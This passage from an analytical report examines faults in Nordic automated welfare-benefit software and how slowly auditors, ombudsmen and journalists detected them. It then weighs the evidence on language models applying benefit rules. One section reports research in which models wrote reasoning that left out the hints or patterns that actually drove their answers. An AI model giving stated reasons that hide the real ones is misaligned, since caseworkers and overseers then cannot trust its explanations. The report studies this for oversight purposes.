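The old rule also ended in stages. From 1 January 2025, municipalities were no longer to send warning letters about the 225 hours, but the cuts continued until the end of June. For those six months, KY had to stop the letters while keeping the rest of the process running.

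Meanwhile, municipalities had to tell each current recipient individually, by the end of March if possible, what rate to expect. Madsen's *Det nye kontanthjælpssystem* presented a timetable in which KY also sent general information and, later, letters stating each person's new rate and supplements. A template published by Københavns Kommune has a field where KY inserts the name of the recipient's benefit. This field needed care because the reform was merging four benefits into one and dropping three of the names.

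KY was to recalculate everyone's benefit on the night before 1 July, according to Schultz, which supplies a case management system to job centres. Københavns Kommune's *Reform af kontanthjælpssystemet* (2026) notes that the reform affected about 9,000 people in Copenhagen alone. An update to a shared system like KY can reach all 98 municipalities at once, and so can a mistake, whereas Swedish municipalities with their own programs each have to make the changes separately.

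The legislators made one part of the law easier to automate. Some young people whose benefits fell sharply get a temporary supplement of 2,000 kroner a month. They qualify based on the categories they belonged to in June and July 2025 rather than on how much they lost, because calculating each person's loss would have given the municipalities too much work.

The supplement ends on 30 June 2027, so someone will have to make sure that KY stops paying it. Yet by December 2025 KOMBIT already had a task for municipalities on abolishing the role of "KY reform lead", according to an agenda in its *Programledermøde* (2025). This may be harmless if the end date is already in the code and ordinary staff know about it.

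The preparations were much more thorough than one would expect if the authorities had let the code lag. But the documents mostly describe plans, and no one seems to have published a count of the people who received the wrong rate in July 2025.

### When a connected system changes

A program can also go wrong because another program has changed. RPA is especially vulnerable because it works through other programs' screens. Lindgren and colleagues conducted 74 interviews in municipalities, at SKR and at companies selling automation, and report that renaming a cell in one connected system can stop a robot.

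When a robot stops, staff usually get an automatic message and can take over the work. A change that leaves the robot running is harder to notice. Suppose an agency starts reporting the mother's other benefits before tax instead of after tax. The field keeps the same name, but the figure rises from 10,000 to 11,000 kronor. If the program does not treat this as a significant change, it subtracts the higher figure and pays her 6,170 kronor instead of 7,170.

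The Danish reform led to a fault of this general kind. For some recipients, KY's recalculation also changed their category in the database that job centres share. STAR (2025) reports in its August fault notes that it had to restore records of absences, such as illness, about once a week, apparently because a change of category had closed them while they were still valid. Until STAR or a caseworker restored the record, a job centre could have mistaken someone on sick leave for someone available for work. STAR does not say in the notes whether anyone lost money.

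STAR (2025) reported in its second IT newsletter of the year that it was also rebuilding the connections between this database and other systems, including the one that carries KY's decisions, and that job centres had to start using the new versions in the same release. In the first newsletter, STAR (2025) had warned that faults were unavoidable despite extensive testing. Making both changes at once may have saved a round of testing, but it makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

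Someone has to watch for such problems, and Lindgren and colleagues found that municipalities were somewhat surprised by this need. Several people who had built robots ended up maintaining them, which they did not want to do.

In Halmstad, on Sweden's west coast, the group that built the robots did not last. Åkesson, Thomsen and Johansson followed the municipality's projects through 38 interviews and dozens of meetings for *AI i byråkratins tjänst*. One robot carried out payments after staff had decided on social assistance. The municipality began organising for automation in 2018 and expected about 30 automations in 2020 alone. But it had too few staff, struggled to recruit more, and found fewer suitable routine tasks than it had hoped. One employee refused to help describe a process, and a department head refused to give a robot access to a system.

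Some staff left and took what they had learned with them. Around the turn of 2022 Halmstad dissolved the group and moved its work to the ordinary IT department. It also created an "automation smithy" to start new projects with a consultant's help, which it closed in 2023. Åkesson and colleagues warn that municipalities can build up technical debt (old solutions that become costly to maintain) and that staff can forget how to do a task by hand. They do not report that the reorganisations led to any wrong payments. Halmstad is good evidence that a municipality can lose the people who understand its robots, but weaker evidence that the robots then drift.

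### Entries that change their meaning

Staff can make a program drift even when its code and connected systems stay the same. They learn which entry in a field produces the result they want, and over time the field's contents no longer match its label.

The best-documented case is the Danish workaround of giving exemptions a false end date. KY processed the dates as before, but they no longer showed when the job centre expected someone to recover. A manager using them to plan reassessments would have found almost nobody due for one.

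The 2025 reform could have encouraged new workarounds. According to Schultz (2025), staff using its system could no longer use the retired types of absence in backdated entries from 10 July. In late July, a caseworker who received a report about June would have had to correct the case another way, perhaps by choosing a current type that roughly fitted. There is no evidence of how often this happened.

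In June, STAR had also introduced automatic checks to block certain incorrect entries (STAR, 2025). They can reject a type of absence that does not exist for a certain category, but they cannot detect a permitted entry that is untrue. Sweden's activity requirement creates a similar temptation. A caseworker who thinks a refusal would be unfair could record a doubtful excuse as acceptable, and the program would treat it like any other acceptable excuse.

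### When the purpose shifts

A municipality may introduce software to give caseworkers more time with clients and later come to value it mainly for saving money. Changing one number in the code may be enough to shift the program toward the new aim. If the program refers every rent increase above 500 kronor to a caseworker, raising the limit to 1,000 will save work, but caseworkers will see fewer households whose circumstances have changed. Even if the code stays the same, managers can cut a post instead of using the saved hours to meet clients.

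Halmstad's stated aims for automation were less manual administration, better service and becoming a more attractive employer, but its criteria for choosing what to automate leaned towards saving time and money. Its evaluation model counted a better working environment as a benefit, but Åkesson and colleagues found almost no assessment of the risks to it. The narrower selection criteria were there more or less from the start, so what looks like a shift of purpose may reflect what the municipality had wanted all along.

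Svensson's *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst* covers five municipalities that had used online applications and RPA in social assistance for one to five years. She interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers in 2020 and again in 2022. They wanted greater efficiency, and also spoke of time for meetings and of helping clients to support themselves. It was doubtful whether they had become more efficient, since the technology itself took a lot of resources. Use seemed to have levelled off, and the municipalities did not know who used the technology or how.

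Of the four kinds of drift, change of purpose has the weakest evidence. No study described here followed a single program while its purpose changed. The two rounds of interviews, in 2020 and 2022, could have revealed such a change, but the results come from brief presentation slides that do not separate the answers by year.

The activity requirement may lead municipalities to focus more on attendance than on whether people find work. Every quarter they must report to the Health and Social Care Inspectorate how many people they have assigned to activities, and how many have had their support refused or reduced for not taking part. An ordinance in Svensk författningssamling (2026) requires them to break the figures down by what prevents people from supporting themselves. The figures don't include how many people found work. In Trelleborg the activity plan was meant to help people find a job,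 but a program built around the new figures would treat the plan mainly as a record of attendance.

### Whether people drift just as much

Caseworkers drift too. Their generosity fell over the decades, but Bergmark and Stranz needed three large surveys to find that out. A municipality could save a dated copy of each version of a program, run the same invented households through the January and June versions, and see within minutes which amounts had changed.

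This is an advantage only if the municipality keeps the versions in order and separates unused rules from current ones. Trelleborg seems to have left them mixed together. Records of decisions can also disappear. STAR deletes KY's decisions from the shared database six years after a case closes, for data protection reasons, though KY may keep its own copies. Errors under the 225-hour rule went back to 2016 and the authorities were still sorting them out in 2023, so six years is not very long.

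Comparing versions also reveals only changes in the code. It would not reveal that an agency had begun to report income before tax, or that staff had entered false end dates. Regularly reassessing real decisions could detect those problems, but Trelleborg appears never to have published a series of error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether its program became more or less accurate.

Lindgren and colleagues point out that a wrongly programmed robot can make many errors very quickly. But it is easier to correct than a habit shared by 20 caseworkers, because a single edit can fix every later decision, as long as the municipality still has someone who knows where to make it.

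## Who finds the errors, and how long it takes

A municipality can correct a program only after someone notices an error. Recipients and caseworkers see individual payments but seldom know whether others have had the same problem. Auditors, state agencies and ombudsmen can compare many cases, but most start looking only after a complaint, a news story or an odd figure.

### Caseworkers and managers

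When the software passes a case to a caseworker, she can read the file, telephone the recipient and change the outcome, but only for that case. Trelleborg's staff got a list of payments each morning, which would help them notice a payment ten times too large, but not a new need that the recipient had never mentioned.

The cuts that KY made without a decision were hard to see for the caseworkers who were supposed to prevent them. The cuts happened when a caseworker had not yet dealt with the task, so she had no particular reason to be looking at the case then. Caseworkers who finished the task in time saw the process work as intended.

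Staff who find a fault may just work around it. If a caseworker learns to extend every exemption by hand before it runs out, her clients get the right amount, but the fault stays in the program and her colleagues have to discover it themselves.

Managers can order a review of old cases, change routines and complain to the supplier. But to know that they should, they need to be able to see that many people have reported the same problem. For *ForvaltIT*, Motzfeldt asked Danish state authorities for cases in which people had complained about digital systems or the systems had caused legal problems. Most authorities had great difficulty finding any, because they filed cases by subject. A complaint that an online form had lost someone's student grant application would be filed under student grants, among thousands of other cases.

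Some authorities had also left complaints about user-friendliness to call centres run by the companies operating the systems, and could not always access the information. A few officials found cases for Motzfeldt by relying on their own memory or asking colleagues. Most of the municipal citizens' advisers she asked turned her down because they could not search their files electronically either. She did not have enough data to say whether the municipalities themselves had the same problem.

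The law requires more of authorities than this. In a case about shoe insoles, the Danish Ombudsman criticised a municipality for not investigating a citizen's report that its supplier might no longer be doing the job properly. Motzfeldt argues that authorities have the same duty to supervise software suppliers, and that they can hardly fulfil it if they don't know how many people have complained. Even a municipality that does know cannot rewrite KY by itself, and has to persuade KOMBIT, which also runs the system for 97 other municipalities.

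### Why the 2021 audits were clean

Accounting firms audit the Danish municipalities every year, while Swedish municipal councils elect their own auditors. Both kinds of auditor can read case files and criticise what they find, as Gothenburg's auditors did with the school placements, but neither can change a decision.

The Danish audits for 2021 included compliance with the 225-hour rule as a separate item to check. According to Folketingets Ombudsmand, STAR said that none of the audit reports it received mentioned a municipality with mistakes still to correct. Yet in April 2023 BDO's focused audit reported 11 types of significant error.

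This is partly because the auditors were answering different questions. STAR used the annual audits to check whether municipalities had corrected the errors it had pointed out. A municipality could reopen every case on its list, start repaying people and get a report without remarks while KY kept sending hearing letters to exempt people. BDO examined whether the municipalities administered the rule lawfully from beginning to end, including whether KY helped or hindered them.

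BDO also chose cases where it expected problems. An auditor who picks files at random may easily miss a fault that affects few people. KL estimated that about 5 per cent of the cuts under the rule lacked a decision. Suppose that one cash-benefit file in ten involves such a cut and that the auditor reads ten files. One file in 200 would then contain the fault, and she would have a 95 per cent chance of missing it. Even if all ten files involved such cuts, the chance would be 60 per cent.

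A reviewer who only checks whether each decision letter is correct will never come across a benefit cut that has no letter. To find those cuts, she has to start from the payments, pick out those that fell, and look for the decision that explains each fall.

Timing may also have contributed. The last municipalities began using KY in November 2021, so their audited year included at most two months of the new system.

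The different questions probably mattered most. No report mentioned outstanding corrections, although municipalities were still repaying people in May 2022. If small samples were the reason, some municipalities would have received remarks and others clean reports. The auditors may have been satisfied that the corrections were under way. An audit report that mentions no problems is weak evidence that a system works, unless it also explains what the auditor looked for.

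### The state agency and the focused audit

Unlike the municipalities, STAR could see the national register, so it noticed people who were both exempt and subject to a cut. It could not use the register to find wrongful cuts like Lene's, where the exemption had already run out.

The agency could demand explanations, remind municipalities of the law and change its own data requirements, as it eventually did with the compulsory end date. It depended on KL for information about what happened in KY. On 14 October 2022 the employment ministry told the Ombudsman that KL expected the municipalities to have changed their routines so that they now followed the rules. Three months later KL told STAR about the design fault behind the cuts made without a decision.

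BDO's auditors opened the files and interviewed the staff, so they did not have to rely on such assurances. They went further than the Ombudsman later did, concluding that KY could not make the administration of the rules secure enough and that it did not meet the general requirements for public IT systems in the Ombudsman's own guide. The audit came six and a half years after the rule took effect. It took place only because the employment minister had asked for it, and it could only recommend changes.

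### The citizens' adviser, the ombudsman and the press

The inquiry in Copenhagen began when Borgerrådgiveren noticed the stray placeholder in one person's letter. He could then ask the employment administration about all 200 letters in the system, which an individual complainant would have had little chance of doing. He did not get the last of its answers until October 2024. He could only make recommendations, one of which was that the administration should regularly check KY's letters for errors. His powers also covered only the city, although KOMBIT had written the letter for the whole country.

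In its annual report for 2017, which Motzfeldt quotes, Copenhagen's office of the citizens' adviser itself warned against relying on the press or the adviser to discover errors, because the damage is done by the time they do. It argued that authorities should assess legal risks before large decisions as consistently as they assess financial ones.

The national ombudsmen can investigate any municipality and ask ministries and agencies for statements, so they see more of the process. But they need something to prompt an investigation, such as the press coverage that led to the KY inquiry or Simon Vinge's complaint about Trelleborg, and they cannot order an authority to switch a system off.

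Journalists have the least formal power, yet they found or publicised several of the faults. They depend on people who come to them and on documents they can obtain, and they can only indirectly force an authority to act. Ramel had to go to court to get Trelleborg's code. Journalists then searched the code for decision rules and found welfare recipients' names in it.

### Detection times

The table lists the faults with published dates. For KY, the times start when the first municipality, or Copenhagen, began using the system, so they are the longest the faults could have gone unnoticed.

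| Fault | Began | Noticed | By whom | Time unnoticed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt people lost benefits under the 225-hour rule | October 2016 | Late 2020 | STAR | About 4 years | Compulsory end date dropped June 2022 |
| KY sent hearing letters based on unconsidered end dates | June 2020 | Spring 2022 | KOMBIT | Up to about 2 years | Workaround October 2022 |
| KY cut benefits without a decision | June 2020 | January 2023 at the latest | KL informed STAR | Up to 2 years 7 months | Redesign due January 2024 |
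| Copenhagen sent unclear letters and did not know which were decisions | October 2021 | March 2023 at the latest | Citizens' adviser | Up to 17 months | Last account of the letters October 2024 |
| Trelleborg's code contained personal data | 2017 | 2020 | Journalists | About 3 years | No published date |
| Gothenburg measured distance to school in a straight line | April 2020 | Within days | Parents | Days | Partly, in 2020 |
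| KY's recalculation closed valid records of absence | July 2025 | August 2025 at the latest | STAR | Up to 2 months | Records restored about once a week |

The Gothenburg parents found errors fastest because they could compare their children's placements. STAR also reacted quickly in 2025, when it expected problems after a major change and was watching for them. The other faults went unnoticed for one to four years. In those cases, the people affected saw only a lower payment or a puzzling letter, or, in Trelleborg, nothing.

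Individuals may have spotted some of these faults earlier without anyone recording it. The social worker who discovered Preben's loss, for example, had found an instance of the first fault in the table. The table also includes only faults that somebody found, and any still undiscovered would make the average longer.

Errors also continued after people had found them. The three faults connected with the 225-hour rule took about six to 18 months to fix or work around after someone reported them. If the 5,700 cases of exempt people losing money were spread evenly from October 2016 to May 2022, about 1,400 arose after STAR first noticed the problem. The real number may be lower, because some municipalities presumably became more careful once STAR warned them.

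### What the Danish Ombudsman requires of public IT systems

Since supervision tends to come late, the Danish Ombudsman has long tried to get authorities to prevent the errors. His starting point is that the ordinary rules still apply when a computer replaces paper, as Folketingets Ombudsmand puts it in an older survey of such cases. From this the Ombudsman has derived a set of requirements for developing a system. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Opgradering af Skatteforvaltningens ESDH-system* (2022) and the KY opinion together give roughly these steps:

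1. Get an overview of the types of case and the processes that the system will cover.
2. Establish which rules apply, both on procedure, such as hearings and reasons, and on substance, such as where the law requires discretion. If the rules are unsuited to automation, consider asking for a change in the law.
3. Decide how the system will comply with those rules in each of the different courses a case might take.
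4. Involve lawyers in all the important phases, including specification, design and testing.
5. Before launch, test the system in the setting where people will use it, together with the other systems and the manual work it depends on.
6. After launch, check that it supports correct decisions as intended.

The responsibility stays with the authority, whether it built the system itself, ordered it from a supplier or bought a standard product.

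For KY, these steps would have required someone to consider what happens if the caseworker does nothing. The legal rule was simple, since a cut is valid only after a decision. Testers could have checked it with one invented recipient by letting KY create the task, leaving it open until payday and looking at the payment. KOMBIT's tests missed the fault, which suggests that they covered cases where staff did what the designers expected. Testing a program together with its users needs to include cases where those users are ill, on holiday or behind with their work.

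The second and third steps failed in the case of the end dates, because exemptions ended on a set date without anyone judging whether they should. The system could instead have created a task for the job centre as the date approached and kept the exemption in force until someone had dealt with the task.

The rule on responsibility is harder to apply to a shared system. It prevents a municipality from blaming Netcompany, which matters to recipients who need to know whom to complain to. But if each of the 98 municipalities had carried out all six steps, they would all have done the same legal analysis. If each assumed that KOMBIT had done it, possibly nobody did it properly. Joint testing would be a sensible solution, provided that the municipalities see the results and someone has the authority to postpone the launch.

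### The cases behind the requirements

The requirements came out of a long series of failures, many of them in the tax administration. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI* (2014) describes EFI, a system for collecting debts to the public sector. In May 2005, when the government was still planning EFI, the Ombudsman asked the tax ministry how it would ensure the system complied with administrative law.

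He had reason to ask, because a municipality had been unable to print an exact copy of the pension notices it had sent. When he investigated 75 cases about police fines, he could not obtain the cases he had originally wanted to examine, and the files often did not show whether the police had heard the person. He suspected that the people who specified and built such systems often had too little legal knowledge available.

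The ministry replied that the project could draw on lawyers if needed. The Ombudsman sent a reminder in December 2007, and two months later the ministry promised to pay special attention to the matter during the design phase. The Ombudsman did not receive a full description of how EFI would comply with the law until March 2014, almost nine years after he had asked for it. By then, part of the system was already running. The ministry also admitted that nobody seemed to have documented compliance along the way.

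In August 2014 the Ombudsman called this very regrettable and set out what sound development requires. But he accepted the ministry's assurance that EFI would handle cases correctly once complete, because he had no immediate grounds to dispute it. In the autumn of 2015, after a report by the government's legal adviser, the ministry stopped all automatic debt collection through EFI and began to shut the system down.

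The Ombudsman asked the right question two years before the planned launch, and it made little difference. He could write letters, but he could not delay the launch until he got a satisfactory answer. Asking early helps mainly when the person asking can also inspect the system or delay its launch.

Another tax system, a joint account for companies' taxes, started in 2013. According to DKNYT's *It-fejl hos Skat betød manglende renteopkrævninger i to år*, a fault in it meant that thousands of companies were not charged interest for more than two years, and some may have filed incorrect annual accounts as a result. The Ombudsman at the time, Jørgen Steen Sørensen, found it extremely unfortunate that the authorities had launched a central system with such large defects, and thought they had failed to advise the companies. An authority that discovers a fault therefore has to repair the program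 and tell the people affected what the fault means for them.

By 2014 the Ombudsman considered the problem general and raised it with the finance ministry in *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav ved indførelse af nye offentlige IT-systemer* (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2014). The justice ministry responded the following year with guidance for all authorities. Justitsministeriet's *Notat om forvaltningsretlige krav til det offentliges it-løsninger* repeats his warning that legal requirements are expensive and difficult to add afterwards.

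The 2022 opinion extended the requirements to upgrades. The tax administration had moved more than 35 million cases and 350 million documents to a new version of its filing system, which seven agencies use. The Ombudsman did not criticise the move or test whether the new version complied with the law, but he pointed out that an upgrade can have unintended effects elsewhere in a system or in connected systems. KY's 2025 recalculation had such an effect on the job centres' absence records.

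KY is good evidence that guidance alone is not enough. The first municipality started using it in June 2020, almost six years after the EFI opinion and more than four years after the justice ministry's note. The tax administration has not solved its own problems either. In *Skatteforvaltningens langvarige udfordringer* (2026), Folketingets Ombudsmand still found it open to criticism that several of its systems gave poor support to people who wanted someone else, such as an accountant or a relative, to represent them. He had followed the matter for years, and full compliance was still some way off. Institut for Menneskerettigheder, the Danish human rights institute, wants the government and parliament to tighten the requirements on authorities that develop digital systems.

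### The inquiry into sickness benefits

While municipalities were introducing KY, the Ombudsman was also following their shared system for sickness benefits, Kommunernes Sygedagpengesystem (KSD). His correspondence about it illustrates how information reaches an ombudsman.

In May 2021 he asked the employment ministry for a new status report on its efforts. He received the reply, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Kommunernes Sygedagpengesystem (KSD)* (2021), in late September. It refers to two meetings, in July and September, at which STAR and KL had discussed the system. In October he asked for another update, to be sent in January. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Kommunernes Sygedagpengesystem (KSD)* (2022) followed at the end of February. It cites STAR's earlier view that errors were being corrected according to plan, which STAR had based on KL's latest status report.

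The Ombudsman was reading a ministry's account of an agency's assessment of what KL, the municipalities' association, had reported. All of them may have been careful and honest, but neither the agency nor the ministry added an independent check of the system. KL said that an independent audit had found no sign of systematic payment errors. That is better evidence than a progress report, but an audit of payments would not necessarily reveal that someone had been denied a hearing or that a letter gave no reasons.

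The letters also show that such supervision is slow. The Ombudsman got two replies between May 2021 and February 2022. A benefits system pays out every month, so a fault present when he first wrote could have affected nine or ten rounds of payments by the time he read the second reply.

### Sweden's audit of state agencies

In 2020, Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, individual income tax and permits to start learning to drive.

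The criticism that the agencies did too little to check whether automated decisions were correct is serious, because few other people would find the errors. People seldom appeal when software grants their application, and no caseworker has seen the file. An agency therefore has to reassess a sample of its decisions to report how many are correct, though it can report their speed without doing so.

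The National Audit Office audits the state, so Trelleborg's program was outside its remit. In a municipality, that job belongs to the elected auditors and the board responsible for the decisions. The board has had a legal duty to check the decisions since July 2022.

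## Which findings carry over to AI that exercises judgment

Trelleborg's program, KY and Gothenburg's school software all followed instructions that people had written. Language models and machine-learned risk scores can propose or make decisions that nobody has reduced to instructions. The Nordic record suggests an argument for caution about them:

1. Fixed-rule software is the easiest kind of decision software to inspect.
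2. It still produced errors that went unnoticed for years, letters that officials could not classify, and explanations that explained little.
3. Software that exercises judgment is harder to inspect, and it does not remove the causes of those faults.
4. It therefore needs at least as much supervision as fixed-rule software.

### How sound the premises are

The first premise is true in principle. A programmer can find the line of code that compares an activity plan's date with today's date, and can run last year's version of the program on the same household. A language model instead calculates its answer from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the ones that contain the limit for a reasonable rent.

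In practice, few people inspected the fixed-rule programs, and the journalists who read Trelleborg's code found it slow work. One test with an unopened task would have revealed KY's worst fault without anyone reading the code. If errors lasted mainly because nobody looked for them, how hard a language model is to interpret may matter less than whether someone regularly checks its results.

The second premise has good support, but the evidence doesn't show how often such software goes wrong, because most of these cases became known through their faults. It also doesn't show that caseworkers do better. The Danish Ombudsman found hearing errors in seven of eight Copenhagen cases that people had handled. That doesn't refute the argument, which only compares two kinds of software.

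The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a language model might remove some of the causes.

### What a language model could do better

The father whose son had an operation in October gets nothing for his train tickets from a fixed-rule program that has no field for them. A language model could read his letter, ask why he made four trips instead of two, and either propose an amount or pass the case on with a summary. It could also ask the single mother whether her child's needs had changed, which would bring up the coeliac disease. When Lene sent in her doctor's statement, a model could have read it the same day, while the caseworker was still behind with her tasks.

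A model can also write reasons for each case instead of choosing a template. Ankestyrelsen criticised inadequate reasons more often than any other error in 2024. Software might also check the reasons given in letters. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that compares the explanation in a Californian food assistance notice with the legal rules. However, its case data come from appeal decisions, so they cover only notices that someone had already disputed.

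Another advantage is that testers can try a model on many versions of the same case. *SNAP scenarios* is a set of questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme, which Jennah Gosciak and colleagues used to study how a chatbot's accuracy affects people's accuracy. Quality control auditors picked realistic questions from more than 3,400 candidates, and at least two auditors reviewed each answer. The dataset marks which personal details can vary without changing the correct answer, so a tester can generate thousands of related questions. If a model approves an application but refuses it when only the applicant's background changes, the tester has found discrimination.

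A municipality could also test a fixed-rule program on thousands of invented households, but those tests would not include a letter about an operation, because the program cannot read one. Nobody could ask a caseworker to decide thousands of test cases.

### Faults of rules and faults of organisation

How much this reply achieves depends on where each fault came from.

| Fault | Main source | Would a capable model help? |
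|---|---|---|
| A child's new diet left no trace on the form | Rigid form and rules | Yes, if it asked |
| A plan that a caseworker forgot to enter led to a refusal | Rigid rule and missing data | Partly, by querying the caseworker |
| An exemption ended on a date nobody had considered | Compulsory field, and no routine for reviewing it | Partly, if the file explained the exemption |
| Silence after a hearing letter led to a cut | Organisation | No |
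| KY cut benefits before anyone had decided | Organisation | No |
| Copenhagen did not know which letters were decisions | Organisation | No |
| Municipalities answered for software they could not change | Organisation | No |

The organisational faults carry over directly because they do not depend on how the software reaches its answer. Suppose KY had used an excellent language model to assess Lene's health. If the payment still changed on the first of the month while the decision task was open, she would have lost the money without a decision, as she did.

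The third row shows that better reading would only partly fix the problem. Job centres often gave only a standard reason for an exemption, which would have been as little use to a model as it was to the caseworker in the benefits office.

Findings about rigid rules carry over less directly. A fixed-rule program misses the same need every time, whereas a model may detect it in one letter and miss it in the next. Such inconsistent errors do less damage in total but are harder to spot than an error that affects many people in the same way, as in Gothenburg.

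### How well language models apply benefit rules

No published test of AI models seems to cover Swedish or Danish social assistance. The closest is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) from Vals AI, a company that tests models. It uses 459 question scenarios about SNAP, the US food assistance program, and policy experts validated what a good answer had to contain. Vals AI tested models without aids, with web search, in a conversation with a simulated recipient, and with both web search and the conversation.

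| Condition | Average score, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| No aids | 28.2% |
| Web search | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% |
| Both | 58.4% |

The large gain from conversation supports the idea that being able to ask questions is an advantage over a fixed form. Newer models have since done better, and on 12 October the leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9 per cent with both aids. These scores measure advice to applicants, and the experts' criteria allow partial credit, so a score of 76.9 per cent does not mean that the model would decide 23 per cent of cases wrongly.

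The models struggled most with local office procedures, recent rule changes, and questions that combined several rules. Swedish social assistance involves all three, and its new activity requirement consists of several interacting rules.

One source of this difficulty is the exception to an exception, where a further condition cancels an exemption. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on 225 scenarios, some from British immigration rules and others from invented texts. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right on an invented law about spacecraft. The researchers ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. All seven original errors denied someone something they were entitled to. More detailed instructions reduced the wrongful refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

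By April most of these failures had disappeared, although the model's name was the same. The change improved accuracy but made supervision harder, because someone else can update a hosted model without telling the municipality that uses it. A municipality that had tested the model in March would have been using a different one a month later. Fixed-rule programs, by contrast, become outdated when nobody updates them. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine as the alternative to such models. Their engine scored perfectly, but the scoring key came from the same formal rules that it ran, so the score shows only that the engine followed those rules, not that the rules were right.

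Calculation is a separate problem, which Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, studied with US tax returns that accountants had written.

| Share of returns entirely correct | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone | 38% | 40% |
| Model answers with web search | 66% | 64% |
| Model writes a program, which calculates | 95% | 52.5% |
| Same, after the model corrects the program using test results | 100% | 85–95% |

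One wrong figure makes a whole return wrong, so GPT-6 got 83 per cent of the individual entries right but only 38 per cent of the returns. Judging by the percentages, the first two rows probably cover 50 returns and the others 40, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is large.

The best use of a language model in calculating a benefit may be to write a fixed-rule program. The municipality would still have to handle the hand-off, the letters and the next change in the norm. Tax forms also have instructions for nearly every line, while the Social Services Act leaves open what counts as "reasonable" or as "special reasons".

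Experts' answers can be wrong too. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US states' unemployment insurance laws. Two commercial products got 58 and 64 per cent right, while always answering yes would have scored 50. STARA, a specialised tool that some of the same researchers had helped develop, got 83 per cent. Many of its apparent errors were provisions that government lawyers had overlooked in a six-month survey, and correcting for these raised its score to 92 per cent. Afane and colleagues did not correct the other two scores in the same way, so 92 is not comparable with 58 and 64.

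None of these tests had much to do with discretion. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested something closer to it. They gave GPT-4o, an older model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. That could mean more equal treatment, but the experiment does not show whether a model would recognize when a sympathetic detail, such as a son's operation, is also a fact that the law may require the municipality to consider.

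### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's letter to the father might say that four trips were reasonable because of the operation. The letter would be clearer than a template, but might not describe what determined the amount.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In one type of experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In another experiment, the correct option in the examples given to the model was always in the same position. Older models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and gave detailed arguments for their answer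 without mentioning the pattern.

These models are well behind current ones, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points to research showing that written reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to reach the answer, but also that a model sometimes keeps writing long after it has settled on one. The steps in a benefit calculation may therefore be more trustworthy than the reasons for finding two visits a month sufficient, since a model could reach that view without working through any steps.

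People also find reasons after they have decided. In Lindesberg, officials appeared to look for more support for a refusal they had already made. With a model, however, the municipality can check the stated reason by resubmitting the father's application without the operation, then with a different name, and repeating each version several times. If removing the operation nearly always lowers the amount, the operation mattered, but if changing the name does so, the letter gave the wrong reason. The results would also show how far different data would have changed the outcome, which the EU Court has said may be enough of an explanation.

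### How well people catch a model's errors

Authorities usually promise that a human will approve what the model proposes. Experiments give reason to doubt how much this helps.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model. When the model gave no sources or explanations, they answered correctly 67.2 per cent of the time if the model was right and 21.8 per cent if it was wrong. They also spent slightly less time on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the exact figures would not apply to ordinary cases.

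*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that participants moved their first guesses towards the model's, but found no evidence that this made them more accurate overall. Those who saw the model's guess without arguments were right 69 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Participants who also saw arguments did better when the guess was wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trust in chatbots and familiarity with them made people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, while scepticism and digital skills helped.

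Suppose a model proposes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. If caseworkers corrected errors at the rate in the first experiment, they would catch 11 and approve 39. Trained caseworkers should do better, because they know the rules and can telephone the applicant, but these experiments did not test them on benefit decisions. A municipality could measure its own caseworkers' correction rate by adding a few proposals it knows to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the caseworkers correct, as long as it stops the ones they miss before any money is paid out.

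The third premise is therefore partly wrong. A model that reads letters and asks questions removes some causes of error but introduces inconsistent answers, doubtful reasons and unannounced updates. The conclusion still holds, because the organisational faults remain and approval by a caseworker is a weaker check than it appears. Supervision would have to rely more on testing the system and reassessing its decisions, since reading the code would reveal little.

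### AI in Nordic welfare agencies

AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, describes systems ranging from fixed decision trees to language models and risk scoring. No Swedish or Danish municipality appears to have published an account of a language model making or proposing social assistance decisions. Some may use language models to summarise notes or draft letters without having announced it.

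In the better-documented examples, state agencies use AI to support decisions rather than make them. According to Flamman, a Swedish weekly, the Social Insurance Agency has used AI since 2019 to help caseworkers interpret medical certificates for young people with diagnoses such as autism and ADHD. One difficulty is judging what the word "tired" means for someone's capacity, which no fixed rule could determine.

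Sweden's employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, has used a machine-learning system since 2020 to help decide which job seekers need more personal support. Officials still formally make the decision but have to justify any departure from the system's recommendation, according to Finér (2026) in *Raportti*, the Kalevi Sorsa Foundation's Finnish summary of its report. An official who agrees with the system avoids that extra work. People readily follow a model anyway, so it would be safer to also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where officials agree with the system.

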